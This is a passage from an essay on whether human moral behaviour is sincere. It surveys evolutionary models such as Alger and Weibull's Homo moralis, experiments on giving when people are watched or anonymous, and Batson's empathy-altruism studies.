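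To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec asked 85 Princeton students who couldn't read Korean to sort 100 Korean characters into "male-like" and "female-like". The students then went through the characters again in a different order, this time guessing each character's category before they saw it and classifying it afterwards. They earned two cents for each correct answer, and the three best performers in each group could win a $40 bonus. When the bonus depended on the guesses, students changed their original classification to agree with their guess on 23.4 per cent of trials, and changed it to disagree on 8.6 per cent. When the bonus depended on the classifications, the figures were 18.3 and 11.7 per cent. Changing a classification couldn't make a guess correct, and it could lose them money. Students with a moderate bias became more confident after confirming a guess, but the most biased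 students did not, perhaps because they no longer believed themselves.

The experiment didn't involve morality, so it shows only that people can deceive themselves in this way for a small prize. In Trivers's theory, self-deceivers don't know their own motives and aren't troubled by this, whereas in Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's model they worry about what they are really like. Wanting to think well of yourself is a self-regarding motive, but a person who didn't care at all about being good would get no pleasure from evidence that she was.

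In *Breakdown of Morality*, Campbell (2012) also thinks that we hide our motives from ourselves, but for a different reason. He compares moral judgments to a contract in which an addict agrees to give money to an organisation she despises if anyone catches her using. Telling yourself that something is wrong commits you more firmly to avoiding it than telling yourself that you would rather not do it. According to Campbell, this works partly because moral judgments draw attention away from what we actually want, and it works less well once we realise what we are doing. These hidden motives need not be selfish. Because Anna loves her mother and knows that she herself is lazy, she might tell herself that she has a duty to visit her.

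### How selection can favour partly moral preferences

These accounts describe why moral feelings or judgments might have spread, but none of them gives a formula for what people would end up wanting. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published the following year, derive one. In their model, people from a large population meet in pairs, and neither can see the other's preferences. Everyone does what she prefers, but how far her preferences spread, whether by inheritance or imitation, depends only on the payoffs she gets. Alger and Weibull allow almost any preferences to compete and ask which are evolutionarily stable, meaning that people who have them do better than a few newcomers with different preferences. The preferences that stand out have the form

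U(x, y) = (1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

where x is what the agent does, y is what her partner does and π is the agent's own payoff. The first part is the payoff she will actually get. The second is the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does. With k at 0 she is entirely selfish. With k at 1 she always does what would be best if everyone did it, which resembles Kant's rule that you should act only on principles you could will as universal law.

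In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish person defects whatever her partner does.

If Anna has some k above zero and her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − k) + 1 × k, or 5 − 4k. She cooperates once k reaches 1/2. If her partner defects, cooperating is worth 3k and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates once k reaches 1/3. She needs less morality to cooperate with a defector because she gives up only 1 unit by doing so, compared with 2 units when her partner cooperates. The moral part of the formula favours cooperation equally in both cases, because it doesn't depend on what her partner does.

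These thresholds assume that she has to either cooperate or defect. Alger and Weibull let people randomise, so cooperation increases gradually with k. In this game, two people with the same k never cooperate if k is 1/4 or less, cooperate two times in three if k is 1/2, and always cooperate once k reaches 2/3.

The value of k that selection favours depends on r, which is how much more often people meet others with the same preferences than they would by chance. If a new preference is very rare, r is roughly the chance that someone who has it meets someone else who has it. In a population of defectors, everyone gets 1. If r is 1/2, a rare cooperator meets another cooperator half the time and gets 3, and otherwise gets 0, for an average of 1.5. Cooperation therefore spreads, although every cooperator would do better in each encounter by defecting.

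More generally, a rare newcomer who does z in a population where everyone else does x gets an average payoff of (1 − r) × π(z, x) + r × π(z, z). This is the formula for U with r in place of k. People whose k equals r have chosen the action that maximizes this payoff, so no newcomer can do better by acting differently.

For full siblings who each take after one of their parents at random, r is 1/2, and for half-siblings it is 1/4. If each child has only an 80 per cent chance of taking after a parent and otherwise copies a random adult, r for full siblings falls to 0.32. If young men learn how to behave on a hunt before some of them move to another community, r falls as more of them move. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that if people meet entirely at random, r is zero and selection favours selfishness. Alger and Weibull add that one person can have a different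 k for each kind of interaction, so she might be quite moral with her family and quite selfish in a large anonymous market. This resembles Kosoy's view that people care less about what is far from them.

The result refutes the claim that natural selection can only produce selfish preferences. It doesn't show that people's moral motives are sincere, because selection in the model depends on what people do, not why they do it. A calculating egoist who always acted like someone with a k of 1/2 would get the same payoffs, so selection could not remove her. Alger and Weibull say that their theory does not address proximate causes.

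### Morality without altruism

With a positive k, Anna gives up some of her own good to act as everyone should, so she isn't selfish in the sense used here. But a positive k isn't concern for others either, because Alger and Weibull's formula doesn't include strangers' good, the O in the earlier formula U = S + w × O. Someone who saw Anna cooperate with a cooperator and took her for an altruist would conclude that her w was at least 2/3, when it might be zero.

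Alger (2022), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Morality and Altruism*, describes cases in which the two motives lead to different behaviour. Suppose Anna and a colleague get 2 each if both use a good method, 1 each if both use a poor one, and nothing if their methods differ. If he uses the poor method and Anna is an altruist, she will use it too, however much she cares about him, because switching would leave them both with nothing. If she instead has a k above 1/2, she will switch to the good method anyway. She would also take the trouble to vote in an election too large for her vote to matter, while an altruist would stay at home.

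Alger also reports later results in which selection favours concern for others. When she and her colleagues modelled everyday material payoffs separately from reproductive success, selection favoured some concern for universal rules combined with either altruism or spite, depending on whether people's reproductive success rises or falls when their neighbours do well. In a separate model of siblings who farm and share food, the stable weight on a sibling's success is close to 0.5 where farming is easy and only about 0.2 where it is hard. Siblings who expect help may work less, which does more damage where farming is hard.

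Other researchers doubt that k is the right summary of human morality. Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) mention two criticisms in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*. Jonathan Newton showed that Alger and Weibull's results can fail if r evolves. Aslıhan Akdeniz, Christopher Graser and Matthijs van Veelen found that altruism does at least as well as Kantian morality if people can randomise.

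Avataneo and colleagues study people who can see each other's preferences. They translate each of psychologist Jonathan Haidt's five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) into a bonus that a player feels for certain outcomes in simple two-person games. Care, for example, rewards whatever leaves the other player best off. They find that at least two of the principles are stable in every game, so selection need not eliminate differences in moral preferences between people in the same situation. Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, also find that different preferences can coexist when one person's contribution to a shared good can easily replace another's. A principle can be stable without being kind, though. Avataneo and colleagues interpret authority as a wish to come out ahead of the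 other player, which is close to a wish for status.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu 2023, revised August 2026) models how preferences evolve when people can choose their partners. Selfish people can do badly because they fail to cooperate, and people who care only about the total payoff can do badly because they accept unfair shares of it. If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, people do well if they put cooperation first and their own share second. When preferences are hidden, people with those priorities no longer reliably do well, because someone who leaves a bad partner may end up with another bad one. The people who still do well want the best total payoff for themselves and their partner, but only when the partner has the same preferences. They get nothing out of dealing with anyone else. Such a person's concern for her own group would be sincere,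 and she would be exaggerating only if she claimed to feel it for everyone.

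## Do people act less morally when no one can see them?

A calculating egoist and someone who sincerely cares about others may behave identically as long as good behaviour brings rewards, but their behaviour should diverge once nobody can see them. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd called Gyges who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to murder the king and take his throne. Glaucon says that people would praise a man who never used such a ring for selfish ends, but privately think him an idiot. Psychologists and economists have run milder versions of this test by hiding people's choices or giving people a way to be selfish without looking selfish.

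The results are easy to overinterpret. Suppose Anna gives a stranger $5 when people are watching and $3 when they aren't. The $2 difference shows that she cares what others think of her. She may give the other $3 because she cares about the stranger, but also out of habit, because she wants to keep thinking well of herself, or because she doesn't quite believe that nobody is watching.

### Sharing money with strangers

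In the dictator game, one participant (the dictator) receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much of it, if any, to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. In 2011, Christoph Engel combined the results of 616 versions of the game. On average, dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half and 5 per cent gave everything.

So most people will give something to a stranger who can neither reward nor punish them. But we can't infer w, the weight Anna puts on strangers' good, directly from her gift. In the formula U = S + w × O, if each dollar is worth the same to both of them, she gives everything if w is above 1 and nothing otherwise. People who split the money equally are presumably following a rule of fairness, or think that a fifth dollar matters more to the stranger than a tenth dollar does to them.

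The experimenters can also often see who gave what. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues reported in 1994 that when they made this impossible, around six in ten dictators gave nothing. That share is far higher than Engel's average, although some participants may have taken the elaborate secrecy as a hint to keep the money.

A later and larger study, *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (Rotella, Sparks and colleagues, 2021), found a much smaller difference. The researchers gave 355 Canadian students $10 each to divide. They told some students that a board would show the group everyone's decisions, next to numbers the students wore round their necks. They truthfully told the others that nobody would know what they decided. In public 62.4 per cent gave half, compared with 53.6 per cent in private, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The test may have been too weak to reveal a larger effect,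 because students in the public condition felt only moderately observed, at 3.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.7 for those in private.

Rotella and colleagues also classified some of the students by their answers to earlier hypothetical questions. Those who preferred equal shares gave an average of $4.46 in public and $4.26 in private, while those who preferred to maximise their own earnings gave $3.62 and $3.09. Neither drop is statistically reliable, but the pattern fits other recent research. *Social observation differentially affects prosocial learning of selfish and prosocial people* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025) cites several studies which found that people with strong prosocial tendencies don't respond to being observed. If that is right, an average fall in generosity combines some people who behave the same either way with others who give mainly for show.

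Being seen matters more when observers can act on what they see. Rotella and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which the correlation between observation and generosity was 0.25 when people expected others to act on the information and 0.12 when they didn't. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (2025), a review of research on shared resources, concludes that people generally cooperate more when others can trace their behaviour. One study it cites involved neighbours, who can act for years on what they learn about each other. Erez Yoeli and colleagues asked Californian residents to join a scheme to prevent power cuts, using sign-up sheets by the mailboxes. About three times as many joined when the sheet had them sign up by name instead of code number, a larger effect than that of a $25 payment.

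People say they prefer to give anonymously. In *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025), 706 participants imagined dividing a donation between two equally good charities, one of which published its donors' names and gifts. They gave about 65 per cent to the other, which kept donors anonymous. But they were not giving real money, and choosing anonymity in front of a researcher is itself a way to look modest.

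### Paying to leave unseen

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, looked for people who share only because someone expects them to. Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University first decided how to divide $10 with a stranger. The experimenters then offered them $9 to leave instead. If a student took the $9, the stranger would get nothing and never learn that there had been money to share.

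Someone who cares only about how much money she and the stranger get should turn this offer down. A selfish person does better by keeping all $10, and a generous one can keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Yet 11 of the 40 participants took the exit, as did 9 of 21 in a second study. Across the two studies, 17 of the 43 people who had intended to give something did not give.

In a private version of the game, the receiver got any gift as an unexplained addition to the payment for another task. Only 1 of 24 dictators paid to leave. This rules out several innocent explanations for leaving, such as that people take any option an experimenter offers or that they dislike being responsible for a stranger's earnings. Both would apply equally when the receiver doesn't know about the game.

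Dana and colleagues suggest a formula for the motive:

U = X − m − a × |e − m|

Here X is the money Anna starts with, m is what she gives, e is what she thinks the receiver expects, and a is how much she minds each dollar of difference between m and e. Suppose she has $10 and thinks the receiver expects $5. If a is 0.5, keeping everything is worth 7.5 to her, giving half is worth 5, and leaving with $9 is worth 9. If a is 1.5, keeping everything is worth only 2.5, so she gives half in the ordinary game. She looks generous to an observer, but she would rather take the $9 and leave the receiver with nothing. In this example, she pays to leave whenever a is above 0.2.

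The formula includes no concern for the receiver's welfare, so it predicts that nobody will give in the private game, but 13 of the 24 people did. The average gift among all 24 was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game that Dana and colleagues ran alongside it. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance. Dana and colleagues also say they don't doubt that some genuine concern for others exists.

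Later experiments confirm that many people share reluctantly. Tomas Broberg and colleagues found in 2007 that dictators would, on average, accept about 82 per cent of the money to avoid playing the game. Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber reported in 2012 that many people who share when they have to play will opt out if they can. Dana and colleagues compare opting out to crossing the street to avoid a beggar.

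In a field experiment Samuel Gaertner published in 1973, a caller who sounded African American told white liberals and conservatives that he had dialled a wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to phone for a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but they were also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid a moral demand by not finding out whether there is one. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In one version, A gave another player $1 and B gave that player $5. In the other version, the other player's payments were reversed, so A was better for both players.

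When choosers knew they were playing the first version, 74 per cent took B. Other participants knew only that each version was equally likely, but could click a button to find out which one they were playing. Forty-four per cent of this second group didn't click. Of all the participants in the group whose interests conflicted with the other player's, only 37 per cent took B.

In the first version, Anna gives up $1 to bring the other player $4, so she should choose B if her w is above 0.25. She should also click, because half the time she will learn that B is worth choosing. If her w is below 0.25, the information is useless to her, so failing to click is not hypocrisy in itself. The 26 per cent who chose A when they knew the facts would have had no reason to look. But fair choices fell by half when the facts were hidden, and no fixed value of w can explain that.

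Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with 54 students at Emory University, half of whom made the choices. They replaced the button with two folders, so that learning the facts took no more effort than avoiding them, and arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Seventy-eight per cent chose fairly when they knew the consequences and 22 per cent when they could avoid knowing, though these percentages come from very few people. The 78 per cent is still remarkably high compared with Hoffman's results under similar secrecy. But the price of giving differed between the two games, and Larson and Capra's participants could do $4 worth of good for each dollar they gave up.

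*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combines 56 comparisons of this kind, covering 6,531 participants. When information was easily available, 40 per cent avoided it, and the chance to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the 37-point fall in the original experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) examines 14 of the studies, in which the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. It also lists later studies with little or no effect, including some in Norway and some about charitable donations.

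Some of this ignorance is just inattention. Grossman and Hua report that it fell sharply when people had to choose whether to learn the facts, and fell further when people would see the facts unless they asked not to. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) compared the usual game with a version in which nobody's image was at stake, using 6,421 participants. Concern for image did lead people to avoid information, but much less than earlier work implied. In a working-paper version with fewer participants, they estimated its influence at less than half of what the usual method suggests.

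People can avoid blame by not learning the consequences of their choices, but often no one else can identify those who chose not to look. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews, in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, treat the audience in such cases as the chooser's own later self, who remembers the choice imperfectly. Two findings support this. According to Medical Xpress (2023), Vu and colleagues found that people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more generous than people who received the information automatically, as one would expect if those looking for an excuse had stayed ignorant. Grossman and van der Weele found that many people will look at the facts after making an ethical decision but not before, and that some will even pay not to know.

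### Fairness that favours the judge

Daniel Batson and colleagues began experiments on moral hypocrisy in the 1990s. They asked students to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another participant, who would believe the assignment was random. One task offered a chance to win a prize and the other was dull. The experimenters provided a coin and mentioned that most people think flipping it is the fairest method.

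In the first coin experiment, 10 of 20 students flipped the coin, and 9 of those 10 gave themselves the better task. With a fair coin, nine or more people out of ten would win only about once in a hundred tries. In later versions, 85 to 90 per cent of those who flipped still took the better task, even when the experimenters labelled the sides of the coin so that nobody could be confused about the result. About half of those who flipped must have won honestly, so roughly 70 to 80 per cent of those who lost took the better task anyway. Students who flipped also thought they had acted more morally than students who chose without flipping.

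In *Moral hypocrisy* (2002), Batson, Thompson and Chen tested whether those high ratings came from the honest winners, and whether the students hadn't been thinking about the relevant standards. They found no support for either explanation. When Batson and colleagues placed a mirror in front of students, those who flipped the coin gave the good task to the other person as often as to themselves. This suggests that students without a mirror had avoided comparing their behaviour with their standards, although the groups were very small.

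Results in this area don't always replicate. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported in 2007 that people also excuse selfish task assignments by members of their own group. Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, repeated the experiment with 610 Americans and ran a political version with 606. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as a failure. The failure casts doubt on the group effect, but the replication didn't directly test the coin flip.

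Moral licensing is the idea that people feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. If this depended only on self-image, the effect should be just as strong when they are alone. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a preregistered meta-analysis, found strong support for a social effect that depends on being observed, but inconclusive support for an effect on how people see themselves. This is a reason to be careful about attributing everything people do in private to self-image.

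Self-interest also influences what people call fair. In three experiments that Peter DeScioli and colleagues published in 2014, one player chose whether to divide money equally or in proportion to effort with a partner who had done a different amount of work. Participants judged whichever rule paid them more to be fairer and more moral, and they changed their views within minutes as they learned which rule that was. When the unequal split no longer matched a difference in effort, those who would have gained from it stopped defending it, apparently because they needed a principle that others might accept.

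DeScioli and colleagues' participants may well have believed what they said. Even if they did, their bias is just as much a problem for someone trying to learn what people value, because the principle a person states depends partly on which side of the bargain she is on at the time.

### When taking is allowed

Another problem with the dictator game is that people can give money but can't take it. In 2007, John List tested versions in which they could do both. He gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to share. In the ordinary version, 71 per cent of dictators gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 35 per cent gave anything, and when they could take all $5, only 10 per cent did. Nicholas Bardsley reported a similar effect the following year.

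Suppose Anna gives $1 in the ordinary game because she prefers that to keeping everything. Being able to take money as well gives her no reason to start keeping everything. If she does, she is probably reacting to how each choice reflects on her. Keeping the extra $5 is the meanest choice in the first game but looks restrained in the last one. Bardsley argued that giving in these games may be largely an artefact of the experiment, because people look to the available options for clues about how to behave.

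But when both players in List's experiment had earned their money by working, about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took, although they could have taken the other player's earnings without penalty. In the simple formula, someone with a w well below 1 should take whatever she can. These dictators were following a norm about property that w doesn't capture, and they may have been entirely sincere.

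### Pictures of eyes

Perhaps people who are kind in private are reacting to a vague feeling of being watched. The best-known evidence comes from a coffee room at Newcastle University, where people paid for drinks through an honesty box. In 2006 Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported that people paid nearly three times as much in weeks when a picture of eyes hung above the price list as in weeks when a picture of flowers did. If a photograph can do this, much anonymous kindness might come from an instinctive concern for reputation that people can't suppress.

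Attempts to repeat the effect have mostly failed. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, found no evidence in two meta-analyses that such cues make people more generous. One covered 26 experiments and 2,700 participants, according to the British Psychological Society. Rotella and colleagues showed some students eyes on a computer screen, and those students neither gave more nor felt more observed than the others. Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues (2018), in *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behaviour among anonymous strangers*, found no effect in a field study.

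Other reviews are less negative. *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and Chen) combined 216 results on many kinds of behaviour and found a small effect, a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) pooled 15 experiments and found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) accepts that the effect is fragile in economic games, but points out that the meta-analysis usually cited against it excluded field studies like the one in the coffee room. He thinks only replications in similar settings can settle the matter.

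Pictures of eyes seem to have very little effect on generosity. This weakens one argument that people give anonymously because their concern for reputation misfires. The outrage experiments described earlier still support a version of that idea, and real observers clearly affect how people act in some settings.

### Lost wallets

Alain Cohn and colleagues tested this outside the laboratory in a 2019 study. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at hotels, banks, museums, police stations and other public places in 40 countries. They said they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee at the desk to take care of it and left. The wallets were transparent and held a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held about $13 in local currency.

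Employees contacted the owner about 40 per cent of the time when the wallet held no money and 51 per cent when it did. In the United States, Britain and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also tried wallets with about $94. In those countries, the rates were 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger one. Most people, including most of the economists they surveyed, had not expected employees to contact the owner more often when the wallet held more money.

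Cohn and colleagues offer two explanations, concern for the owner and reluctance to feel like a thief. When they left the key out of some wallets, reports fell by about nine percentage points. A key is valuable only to its owner, so this suggests that people were concerned for the owner. The effect of the money is harder to explain by concern alone, and they think keeping a larger sum makes people feel more like thieves. Someone who reports a wallet to avoid that feeling is protecting her self-image by being honest.

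The employees were at work and had been seen by the person who handed in the wallet, so they were not invisible. Employees who sent no email were also not necessarily dishonest. When other researchers repeated the study in China, they found a similar rate of emails but recovered many more wallets than they received emails, because employees had often kept the wallets safe without writing to anyone.

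### How much survives

Several of these experiments allow a rough calculation of how much good behaviour remains when people can avoid scrutiny or find an excuse.

| Comparison | With scrutiny or full knowledge | With privacy or an excuse | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave half, in public or in private (Rotella and colleagues) | 62.4% | 53.6% | 86% |
| Average gift, receiver informed or not (Dana and colleagues) | $2.67 | $1.79 | 67% |
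| Gave something, before or after the offer to leave (Dana and colleagues) | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Chose fairly, facts shown or avoidable (Dana, Weber and Kuang) | 74% | 37% | 50% |
| Chose fairly, facts shown or avoidable (Larson and Capra) | 78% | 22% | 28% |

The lower figures come from small experiments that gave people an excuse as well as anonymity, and the meta-analysis suggests that such experiments exaggerate the effect. If 74 per cent of people chose fairly to begin with, the average fall of 15.6 percentage points that Vu and colleagues found would leave about four-fifths of the fair choices. But in Yoeli's study, identifying people by code numbers cut sign-ups to about a third, even though these people had to go on living next to one another.

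The figures describe groups much better than individuals. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (2026) cites studies in which people's choices in economic games correlated at about 0.6 with their choices six weeks later, but at only 0.36 with their choices four months later. We could therefore learn little about Anna from one private decision.

When strangers interact briefly over small sums, a reasonable estimate is that two-thirds to nine-tenths of their generous behaviour remains when no one can see them, and half to four-fifths remains when they also have a convenient excuse not to be generous. The share that remains in private may be much lower among neighbours or colleagues, who can reward good behaviour for years. These shares are upper limits on how much generous behaviour comes from concern for other people, since habit and self-image account for some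 of the generosity that remains.

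## Do people ever help others for the others' sake?

Psychological egoism is the thesis that a person wants nothing for its own sake except her own good. An egoist can accept that Anna gives money to strangers when nobody can see her, but he will say that she does it to feel good or avoid guilt, and that she would stop if she could get the same feeling more easily. In the formula U = S + w × O, this makes w zero for everyone. The signalling hypothesis doesn't require a claim this strong, and Kosoy, who thinks most people care a little about others, would reject it. But if egoism is true, even private generosity never comes from concern for other people.

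Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, define egoism and altruism by a motive's ultimate goal, meaning what the person wants as an end and not as a means to something else. ("Ultimate" here doesn't refer to the evolutionary causes discussed earlier.) A motive is altruistic if its ultimate goal is another person's welfare, and someone can have altruistic and egoistic motives at the same time. Altruism doesn't require sacrifice, since you can hug a sad friend for her sake without giving anything up. Sacrifice can also have an egoistic motive. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade may want to avoid the guilt of letting his comrades die, or to gain a reward in the next life.

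### Does wanting to help make helping selfish?

A person can act on her own desires without acting for her own sake. Some people argue that we always act for ourselves because we always do what we most want to do. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied in a 1958 essay that they confuse whose desire it is with what the desire is for. If Anna sends a shelter a cheque because she wants its roof mended, the desire is hers but isn't about her, just as most of her beliefs aren't about her. We could call everything people want to do "selfish", but then a thief and a kidney donor would both be selfish, and we would need a new word for the difference between them.

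A better argument is that helping feels good, so perhaps Anna helps for the sake of the feeling. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, replied in his sermons of 1726 that we get pleasure from an outcome because we already wanted it. Someone who doesn't care whether the shelter has a roof gets no pleasure from hearing that the builders have finished it. Feinberg made the related point that pleasure can regularly accompany helping without being its purpose. He borrowed William James's comparison to an ocean liner, which burns coal on every crossing even though burning coal isn't the purpose of the trip.

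Butler's argument shows that pleasure in helping is not evidence of egoism, but it doesn't show that egoism is false. Once Anna learns that helping feels good, she may start helping for that reason, as someone may keep eating for pleasure after he is no longer hungry. And many desires for things other than pleasure, such as a desire for fame, are still desires for one's own good.

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that evolution would be unlikely to produce only selfish motives. When a child is in danger, a purely pleasure-seeking parent has to notice the danger, feel distressed by it and believe that helping the child will end the distress. A parent who wants the child to be safe can skip the last two steps. A parent with both motives can still act if one of them fails. For example, if the desire for the child's safety fails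 in one emergency out of 20 and the distress fails independently in one out of 10, both fail in only one out of 200.

Stephen Stich, another philosopher, objected that selection could have made selfish motives just as reliable, for example by giving parents an unshakeable belief that helping their children will relieve their own distress. In *Altruism* (2010), Stich, Doris and Roedder conclude that neither side has made a convincing case from evolution, but they are more hopeful about experiments in social psychology.

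### Watching Elaine

The best-known of these are by Daniel Batson, whose coin-flip studies found so much hypocrisy. He and Shaw explain the method with a story about two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, suddenly starts paying a lot of attention to Frank, who is rich. Frank can't tell whether she wants him or a seat at the weekend's concert. Then her father sends her two tickets and she invites John, which suggests she wanted the concert. When an act could serve either of two goals, an experimenter can find out which one the person wants by letting her reach one without the other.

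The most popular egoistic explanation of helping is that other people's suffering upsets us and we help to stop feeling upset. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* take an early example from John Aubrey's *Brief Lives*, in which Thomas Hobbes gave money to a beggar and explained that it relieved his own distress as well as the beggar's. But Hobbes could also have relieved his distress by walking away. If people help only to feel better, they should help less when it is easy to leave.

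Batson and colleagues tested this in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). Female students watched another young woman, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks and struggling to bear them. They could then take the remaining shocks in her place. Some knew that they would have to keep watching if they refused, and others knew that they could stop. In the first experiment, with 44 students, Batson and colleagues varied empathy by showing each student that Elaine's values and interests were either like or unlike her own. In the second, they gave the students a placebo and said that it would cause either warm feelings or uneasiness. Students who attributed their warm feelings to the pill thought that Elaine's suffering had mainly upset them, while those who attributed their uneasiness to it thought that they mainly felt sympathy for her.

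The table shows how many students offered to take Elaine's place.

| | Could stop watching | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| First experiment, high empathy | 91% | 82% |
| Second experiment, mainly distress | 33% | 75% |
| Second experiment, mainly empathy | 83% | 58% |

Students with little empathy behaved as the egoist expects. Most helped if they would otherwise have had to watch, and most left if they could. Students who felt empathy helped whether or not they could leave. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact percentages mean little, but Batson and Shaw report the same pattern in more than half a dozen similar experiments.

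But a student who leaves the room can still remember Elaine. If she feels empathy, she might expect the memory to bother her all evening, and take the shocks to prevent that. In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by telling some participants that a training exercise would soon make them forget the person in need. Those of them who felt empathy still helped.

### Guilt, sadness and oneness

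Batson and colleagues tested whether people who feel empathy help because they expect to feel especially guilty if they don't. They gave participants excuses for not helping, assuming that a good excuse reduces guilt. In one study, participants could promise some of their time to a young woman in need, on a form that showed how seven earlier people had responded. Participants with low empathy were less likely to agree when only two of the seven had agreed than when five had, but those with high empathy agreed at a high rate in both cases.

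In another study, volunteers could take a stranger's shocks only if they first passed a test. If the test was hard, someone who wanted to avoid guilt could volunteer and then fail without being blamed. When participants believed that most people failed the test, those with low empathy did worse and those with high empathy did better.

Or people may help because they look forward to praise, or to feeling proud of themselves. If so, they should be disappointed when the problem goes away without their help. Batson and colleagues told participants that they could save another person from shocks, then told some of them that the shocks had been cancelled by chance. Participants with high empathy were as pleased when the shocks were cancelled as when they helped.

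The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to cheer themselves up. They told some participants that a drug would temporarily keep their mood from changing, whatever they did. These participants helped less, although they felt just as much empathy. Batson and Shaw suspect that the talk about the drug distracted them from the victim. When Batson and colleagues instead told people that something pleasant would soon improve their mood whether they helped or not, those with high empathy still helped more than those with low empathy. Cialdini and Mark Schaller ran a similar experiment and claimed that it supported their theory, but admitted that the evidence was weak.

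Ten years later, Cialdini and colleagues suggested that we help people with whom we feel a sense of oneness, because we see part of ourselves in them. They asked students to imagine a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative in trouble. The students' sense of overlap with the person predicted how much they said they would help, and once the researchers accounted for this overlap, empathy made no further difference. Batson and colleagues responded with an experiment in which the person in need attended either the participants' own university or a rival one. Empathy increased helping about equally for both, and a sense of merging with the person didn't explain the increase.

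Oneness probably wouldn't support egoism either, even if it explained why people help. Anna may feel that she and her sister are one, but when her sister burns her hand, Anna doesn't expect her own hand to hurt. If she runs for cold water anyway, she is trying to relieve someone else's pain.

A determined egoist can still explain each experiment by a different selfish motive, inventing a new one if necessary. Stich, Doris and Roedder accept that Batson's experiments have not settled the dispute, but think they have advanced it more than centuries of philosophical argument did. That seems fair, because the egoist now has to believe that people who feel empathy always seek some private benefit, and that the benefit changes whenever an experimenter finds a way to offer it without helping.

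Altruism of this kind can conflict with morality. In a study Batson and colleagues published in 1995, participants could move Sheri, a sick child, up a charity's waiting list, ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. Most of those who had been encouraged to imagine her feelings did so, compared with about a third of the others. The participants who moved her up acted for her sake and treated the other children unfairly. If they say that everyone's needs should count equally, they are misdescribing what they want, even though it isn't selfish. Batson also argues, in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), that people may care about a group as a whole, or about upholding principles such as fairness. An agent with a positive k in Alger and Weibull's model is motivated to uphold a principle.

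### Warm glow

Economists have approached the same problem through donations. James Andreoni proposed around 1990 that donors care about two things, how much a good cause receives and how much of it they gave themselves. He called the second motive "warm glow". We could add it to Anna's formula:

U = S + w × O + v × g

where g is the amount Anna gives and v is how much she enjoys giving each unit. A person with a high v and a w of zero would give generously and not mind if the money did no good, as long as she didn't find out.

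Taxes can help tell the motives apart. Suppose Anna has 100 units of money and gives 40 to a shelter that has no other donors. The government then taxes her 20 units and gives them to the shelter. If she cares only about how much she and the shelter end up with, she will cut her gift to 20, so that the shelter still has 40 and she still has 60. Economists call this complete crowding out. But if she cares only about the act of giving, and always gives two-fifths of what she has, she will give 32 of her remaining 80. The 20-unit tax then crowds out only 8 units of her gift.

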